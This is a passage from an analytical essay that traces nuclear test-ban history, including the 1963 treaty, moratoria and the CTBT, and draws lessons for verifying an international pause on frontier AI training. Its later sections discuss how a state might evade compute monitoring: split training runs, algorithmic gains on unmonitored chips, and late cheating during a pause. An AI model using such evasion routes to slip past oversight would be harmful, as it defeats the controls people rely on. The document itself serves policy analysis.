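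A second rule applies to every other environment, which in practice means underground. A party may not set off an explosion there if it spreads radioactive debris beyond that country's borders. A test that vents gas into the air is therefore legal as long as no debris leaves the country. The article sets no minimum quantity of debris. It also states that the rule does not preclude a later treaty banning all nuclear tests, including underground ones.

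The withdrawal clause took more bargaining. The White House needed one to get the treaty through the Senate, and Harriman brought wording that tied withdrawal to nuclear explosions by others. Washington had Chinese tests in mind, though Moscow could equally have read the wording as covering French ones. Gromyko refused to let the clause mention explosions, possibly because it would look as if the Americans were pressing him to deal with China. The negotiators settled on allowing withdrawal if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject jeopardized a country's supreme interests. A party must give three months' notice before withdrawing, according to the text in the American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement by the Heads of Delegations* (1963).

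The treaty has no inspectors, control posts or international monitoring body. NTI's *Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT)* describes the understanding that each party would check on the others by its own national means. Those means were good enough for the banned environments because sound, radio pulses and airborne debris travel far beyond the testing country's borders. American acoustic sensors had picked up the first Soviet shot of September 1961 almost at once, and analysts could guess its yield at about 150 kilotons before any seismic data came in. The debris rule suits this kind of monitoring particularly well because it prohibits debris outside the tester's territory, where other countries are free to collect it. A government that could lawfully test underground also had less to gain from a secret test in the air.

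Space was the least certain part of the treaty. In August 1963 Adrian Fisher of the US arms control agency backed plans for detection satellites partly because their "mere existence" in orbit would show that the United States meant to police every environment.

### The price in Washington

The Joint Chiefs could have sunk the treaty by testifying against it. In April 1963 they had told McNamara that the United States needed an energetic test programme "in all environments" to achieve or maintain superiority. On 12 August they endorsed the treaty on four conditions, which became known as safeguards:

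- an "aggressive" programme of underground tests
- well-supported weapons laboratories that would keep making progress
- readiness to resume atmospheric tests if national security required it
- better monitoring of nuclear activity abroad

Carl Kaysen, one of Kennedy's aides, later called this a "high price". The third safeguard kept ships, aircraft, laboratories and staff on standby until Congress ended it in 1993, at a total cost of $1.6 billion to $3 billion. The first had a larger effect because it committed the president to something the treaty only permitted. One senator cited that commitment to reassure colleagues during the Senate debate, which is preserved in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

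McNamara made a similar argument abroad, telling the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, that the treaty would leave the United States with nuclear technology the Soviets could never obtain. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, well above the required two-thirds, and it entered into force on 10 October.

### Testing moves underground

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain never tested in the atmosphere again. The average radiation dose from fallout peaked in 1963 and then declined. More than 90 governments had signed the treaty by 12 September 1963 (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*), and the number later passed 100.

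France and China did not join the treaty, which they regarded as superpower hypocrisy. Kennedy had hinted to President de Gaulle that American help might make French atmospheric tests unnecessary, but de Gaulle replied that conditional aid was incompatible with sovereignty. France moved its tests to the South Pacific and kept testing in the atmosphere until the mid-1970s. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964 and tested in the atmosphere until 1980.

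The tally in the table comes from *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*, a paper by the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for a full test ban.

| Country | Atmospheric tests | Underground tests |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 215 | 815 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 496 |
| Britain | 21 | 24 |
| France | 50 | 160 |
| China | 23 | 22 |
| India, Pakistan and North Korea | 0 | 11 |
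| Total | 528 | 1,528 |

After the treaty, France and China added about 69 atmospheric tests to the 455 that the three signatories had already carried out. This excludes four French tests that came before the treaty.

The three signatories conducted 1,335 underground tests. Some of these, mostly American, came before the treaty. Even if as many as 150 did, the three countries still averaged about 41 underground tests a year from the treaty until the last American test in 1992. Between 1953 and 1958 they had averaged about 39 atmospheric tests a year. The treaty brought testing down from the peak of 1961 and 1962, when the superpowers conducted more than 100 tests a year, but only to about its level before the moratorium. The explosions were much smaller, however. By NRDC's estimate, all the Soviet tests outside 1961 and 1962, including almost 500 underground, accounted for only 23 percent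 of the total explosive yield of Soviet tests.

### Did it get in the way of a full ban?

The treaty worked as a health measure, and Burr and Montford call it a significant success on those grounds. It also held without inspectors. It was much less effective as arms control. Burr and Montford argue that it helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine. It also did little to stop new countries from testing. India's first test, in 1974, was underground, which the treaty allowed.

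Critics also argue that the partial ban removed the pressure for a complete one. Fallout had drawn the public into the debate, and there was far less fallout after 1963. This objection is weak for 1963 itself, because the realistic alternative was more atmospheric testing, not a comprehensive ban. Khrushchev had withdrawn his offer of inspections, and the Senate might well have rejected a comprehensive treaty.

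The objection is stronger for the years that followed. Richards and Zavales judge that monitoring met Washington's 1963 standard by the late 1960s, yet a comprehensive treaty took until 1996. American arms control officials had predicted in February 1963 that a test ban would improve the chances of further measures against the spread of nuclear weapons, and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) partly supports this prediction. But the safeguards worked against further limits on testing itself. They gave the laboratories a permanent programme to defend, while the public no longer had much reason to object to it.

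### From the 150-kiloton limit to the 1996 treaty

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty did not enter into force until December 1990. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* describes it as stuck in the Senate during the Reagan years over alleged Soviet cheating. Geology was part of the difficulty, since an analyst who applied the formula for Nevada tests to a test in Kazakhstan would overestimate its yield. Talks on a comprehensive ban resumed in 1977 and failed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

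Seismologists kept working on monitoring when diplomats stopped negotiating. From 1976 to 1996 the Group of Scientific Experts, an international body attached to the disarmament conference in Geneva, designed a worldwide system for exchanging seismic data and ran three large trials of it. The group had two decades, compared with seven weeks for the experts of 1958, and tried out much of the monitoring system before the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty existed.

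Voluntary restraint again came first. The Soviet Union announced a one-year moratorium in October 1991, after protests in Kazakhstan. According to Cortright, supporters in Congress added a nine-month US testing halt to a spending bill that contained money for President George H. W. Bush's home state of Texas, and he reluctantly signed it in October 1992. Clinton extended the halt and opened negotiations. In 1995 his administration decided that the ban should cover explosions of any size, including hydronuclear experiments like those Los Alamos had secretly conducted during the 1958–61 moratorium.

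India blocked consensus in Geneva, so supporters took the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. It bans all nuclear explosions and provides for the on-site inspections that Khrushchev had refused. But it takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. The US Senate voted it down in 1999, by 51 to 48, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. By October 2026 the treaty had 188 signatures and still lacked nine of the required ratifications, including those of the United States, Russia and China, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Its monitoring stations already operate, but nobody can order an on-site inspection until the treaty takes effect.

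Even so, no country except North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon since India and Pakistan did in 1998, and North Korea's last test was in 2017. This restraint again rests largely on national moratoria, now supported by a global monitoring network and a signed treaty.

### The American call to resume testing

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Within days his energy secretary said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Vladimir Putin said Russia would test if the United States did. In February 2026 American officials accused China of a secret test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020, which China denied. An American official put the event's magnitude at about 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. That is two units below the threshold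 negotiators discussed in 1960, which makes the seismic signal about a hundred times weaker. The available seismic data are inconclusive.

The same official, Christopher Yeaw, said the United States was ready to match the alleged Chinese and Russian tests with low-yield tests of its own (Tandon 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). In March another official told senators that the government had made no decision on a programme, and did not rule out full-scale explosions. As of September the United States had taken no active steps that year to resume explosive testing, though the Arms Control Association's director believed the White House was still exploring its options. Cortright estimates that preparing the Nevada site could take 18 months or more.

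Detecting small nuclear tests is a concern again. On 30 September 2026 the US government set off a chemical explosion in a Nevada tunnel to improve its ability to detect them. According to Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, the explosion imitated a decoupled shot, the concealment method Latter worked out in 1959. A week later CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) relayed a CNN report, based on one unnamed source, that the two governments had discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, an idea China raised first.

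## How AI governance writers use this history

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, begins an August 2026 essay with the dispute over whether to allow three inspections or seven, and says that anyone designing verifiable limits on AI should study it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines test bans alongside treaties that limit missiles and the spread of nuclear weapons.

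Other writers draw on different arms control precedents. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from the AI company Anthropic, calls for the option of a verifiable pause and cites the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, draft a full treaty and use the 1974 limit of 150 kilotons on underground nuclear tests as a precedent for capping AI training. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveys how treaties end, from the naval limits of 1922 to the Paris climate agreement, but leaves out the test bans. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* draws on the failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy.

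In *Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock*, a commentary published by RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, Cleobury (2024) defends moratoria as a tool for subjects on which states cannot yet agree, including military AI. Cleobury cites the later testing moratorium, which preceded talks on the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, as an example of how a state can signal that it will negotiate in good faith.

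Of these writers, only Daley and Baker look closely at test bans, and neither discusses the 1958 pause at length. Anyone comparing that pause with an AI pause has little earlier analysis to build on.

### What an AI pause would have to stop

Developers make an AI model by running data through it on thousands of specialized chips and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until it performs better. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computation that optimizes these parameters, including later rounds that refine a finished model. They measure a run's size by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. A compute threshold is a number of operations set as a limit or as the point at which runs must be reported.

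Their draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data center, and smaller runs would need none. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the cap. The draft also forbids anyone to keep more computing power outside monitored facilities than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Those chips were worth about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, they would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, but only a week to perform 10²².

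A halt to training would require its parties to give up more than the halt to testing did. During the moratorium, the United States and the Soviet Union could keep building bombs to designs they had already tested. A training run produces the AI system itself, so a halt would stop production as well as research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that developers could still sell access to existing models.

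The 150-kiloton limit also restricted explosive power directly, whereas the amount of computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it.

### Pausing before anyone can verify

Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The 1958 pause would not have met this condition. Eisenhower asked for a matching Soviet halt and for talks, but the monitoring network that experts had just designed had not been built. If he had waited for agreed verification, there would have been no pause before he left office. Instead, he got a pause that lasted almost three years, while fear of secret Soviet tests grew in Washington.

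Pausing before negotiating a treaty is attractive because it is faster. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to implement, and doubts that such a process would produce a deal on superintelligence. The test moratorium Eisenhower offered in August 1958 was set to start ten weeks later.

Cleobury recounts that when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they agreed on the need for prudence in developing military AI and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Unlike Eisenhower's offer, these statements did not commit either country to stop anything.

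Anthropic adds that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The trigger in 1958 was a date, and all three countries tested as fast as they could before it arrived. An AI pause with an announced start would encourage the same rush. Scher and colleagues' draft would limit the benefit of rushing because it counts any further training of an older model as post-training, which has a lower cap of 10²³ operations. A developer therefore could not start a large model before the deadline and finish it afterwards.

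The 1958 testing pause had no body to rule on violations or on what counted as a test. Eisenhower chose to overlook the Soviet tests that November, and his government secretly decided how small an explosion had to be to fall outside the pause. The draft AI treaty gives such questions to a technical body, but the United States and China could each veto its decisions. The two governments would therefore be left to settle a serious dispute between themselves.

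### Ending a pause

Finke found that none of the surveyed treaties sets conditions for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly cover early withdrawal by individual countries. A fixed time limit is easy to verify, but developers who expect a pause to lapse can spend its last months getting ready. Finke does not mention the Soviet return to testing in 1961, which is a good example of such preparation. Soviet crews worked at the test sites for many months before Moscow announced anything. The Soviet promise had no expiry date, so leaving out a time limit does not prevent preparation either.

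Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for raising the compute limit. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken so far. Finke chose this period to give the parties time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement starts building.

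Four months' notice is slightly more than the 1963 treaty requires and far more than the two days' warning of 1961, but it might still be too short. After the Soviet Union resumed testing, the United States needed more than seven months to restart atmospheric tests. A government that has already prepared loses little by giving notice, and its rival may only then begin to catch up.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) uses an economic model to give another reason the length of a pause matters. In it, a leading country and a follower six months behind both stop improving their AI models but keep building data centers. Computing power doubles every six months, so a country that cheats late in the pause can advance faster than one that cheats early. The follower would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader if it cheated at the start, but only 5.7 months if it cheated two years in.

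As this time shrinks, deterring a secret advance requires more monitoring. In Gan's example, after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the parties. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to about 32 months. The pause proposed in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, from 2035 to 2040, would have to last 60 months. Gan's figures depend on assumed payoffs, so they are not forecasts, but the mechanism is plausible. Weapon designers built up a similar backlog during the moratorium. By 1961, Soviet engineers had three years' worth of designs waiting to be tested.

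### Outsiders and open routes

France tested during the moratorium and neither superpower responded with tests of its own, because a few French bombs could not change the balance between them. An outsider would matter much more in AI if it could overtake the countries that had paused. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint US-Chinese pause without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. Their draft therefore relies on export controls and sanctions against outsiders, and allows countries to disrupt a dangerous project by other means if those fail.

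Progress could also continue under the agreement through methods that its limits do not cover. Finke says a compute limit would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, training a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take about 4 × 10²². The 16 unmonitored chips that would need two years to train it today could then train an equally capable model in 27 days.

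Testing similarly moved underground after 1963, where monitoring was weakest. But underground tests spared the public most of the fallout, so the partial ban still achieved one of its purposes. Moving from larger training runs to better algorithms has no such benefit, since the resulting model would be just as capable and dangerous.

Scher and colleagues would close this route by banning some AI research. They think inspectors could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. This is the least convincing part of their plan, because research leaves less to observe than a data center does, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* does not settle which research should be banned.

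### Daley's three warnings

Daley considers a more modest agreement than a pause. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation on covered chips, and would prohibit large runs that nobody had declared or monitored. Companies would keep records that reveal tampering. A joint technical body would compare these with chip inventories and ask for access when it found discrepancies. Both countries could continue to develop AI, but each would get warning of what the other was doing. Daley assumes, without trying to prove it, that both want this.

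The first warning is that giving one side enough access to reassure it exposes the other side's secrets. Daley takes this from Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use it to explain why arms control is so rare. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos, which satellites can count, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter could make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Data centers fall between the two. They are large and use a lot of power, but one cluster may serve customers, researchers and the military. An inspector checking the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilize its chips and where its bottlenecks are.

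Khrushchev also worried that inspectors might discover Soviet weakness. McDonnell, writing about nuclear risks rather than AI, draws a similar rule from the moratorium and two other Cold War cases: verification should be intrusive enough to catch cheating in time, but not so intrusive that it becomes intelligence collection.

Daley also warns about remote monitoring, which many people hope will avoid this problem. The software that spots a prohibited training run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking records. A series of reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and outages might show how reliable a country's computing is. A government must also consider what a rival could learn from stored records a few years later, using better AI.

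The third warning, from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, is that politicians decide how much doubt to accept about what monitoring instruments might miss. Daley's example is decoupling, which means muffling a test by setting it off in a large cavity. The method was real, but opponents of a ban could choose the assumptions that made it look easiest. Opponents of a compute threshold could do the same with training runs split across several sites.

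These problems reinforce one another. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves its rival less certain about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand stricter verification, which renews the fear of spying. Daley concludes that a better monitoring system can make agreement harder.

The test-ban talks support this only in part. Better seismology helped bring the American demand down from 20 inspections a year to seven, so improved monitoring can also make a government ask for fewer inspections. But Moscow cited the same research as a reason to allow none.

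Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability, which means that a monitoring system should separate proof of compliance from all other information, and the inspected country should be able to check what the inspectors collected and kept. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks of this other information in six limited tasks, but not across a whole agreement with a hostile state trying to exploit it. Daley also wants trusted panels to test possible ways to cheat under assumptions fixed beforehand, so that opponents cannot invent a new technical objection whenever agreement is close.

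Joint testing should begin before governments commit to fixed positions, as it did with the seismologists of the Group of Scientific Experts. Their work took two decades, and Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles. The system would also have to detect a prohibited model while it is still in training, because once a government has trained and copied the model, discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

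### Baker's case for optimism

Baker is more hopeful. Baker identifies the main obstacles to verifying limits on large training runs and asks whether any nuclear agreement overcame one at least as hard, concluding that most would be manageable if engineers and governments prepared first. Engineers would need to develop affordable ways to check what chips are doing without exposing data or creating security holes, for example through a tamper-evident log on the chip. Governments would need to set up a limited verification system early, with powers they could expand later.

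The second recommendation rests on good evidence, because every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one. International inspectors in Iraq originally checked only the nuclear sites the government had declared, and missed a secret weapons programme in neighbouring buildings. After the programme was discovered in 1991, governments gave inspectors wider powers. An AI verification system that covered only declared data centers would have the same gap.

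Test bans have a strong record in Baker's study, which finds no clear violation, although a suspected nuclear explosion in 1979 remains unresolved. The international network detected all six of North Korea's known tests. But that network mostly monitors from a distance and does not need access to laboratories. AI verification would depend on access, which the negotiators of 1958–63 could not agree on. Baker also counts an obstacle as manageable if at least one nuclear agreement overcame it, so talks that failed over the same obstacle have little effect on the result.

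### Is a training run enough like a bomb test?

A common objection to the comparison is that nuclear tests are easier to detect than AI training runs. *What If Anthropic Is Right* says that test explosions left "unmistakable signatures". This was true of explosions in the air but not of small underground tests, which could be mistaken for earthquakes.

Data centers present a similar problem. Daley answers the objection by arguing that a large training run is a visible industrial event because it needs so many chips and so much power. But an observer who sees the data center cannot tell whether its chips are training a new model or running an old one for customers. Scher and colleagues make this distinction the first task of chip monitoring and expect inspectors to need continuing physical access at the start. A country would have months to catch a training run in progress, though, whereas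 a bomb test is over in an instant.

AI chips are general-purpose and commercially valuable, which makes intrusive checks expensive. Baker argues that civilian nuclear power raised similar problems, since the equipment that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. Companies in countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put them at a disadvantage, and the nuclear powers helped ease this fear by volunteering their own commercial plants for inspection. The comparison with testing is less encouraging because hardly anyone earned money from nuclear explosions, so governments could ban them in three environments without hurting an industry.

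The possibility of a decisive lead is a harder problem. *The Selfish Moratorium* quotes a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and answers that states may want a pause out of self-interest. Daley concedes that a country expecting a small lead to become a lasting monopoly would have no reason to accept monitoring. Kennedy's advisers had more room for error. The Panofsky panel thought secret Soviet testing might put Moscow ahead in three to four years, whereas a cheating follower in Gan's model needs a year at most.

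*Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen* goes further and calls a pause without detectable cheating "meaningless". It contrasts AI with nuclear tests, which are now nearly impossible to hide. But the 1958 moratorium held even though neither side could reliably identify a small underground test. The Soviet Union probably did not cheat, and it ended the pause openly. Some risk of exposure was enough to make secret testing unattractive, at least while the likely gains were modest.

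A few months of secret AI training might produce a decisive lead, and a government that expected this might accept a much higher risk of exposure than Khrushchev did. The history shows that an imperfectly verified pause can be meaningful, but it does not show that such a pause on AI would be safe.

Verification could help even if it can't guarantee detection, by slowing down cheating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long for governments that might spend billions of dollars on evasion. At 100 times, a run that normally takes three months would take 25 years.
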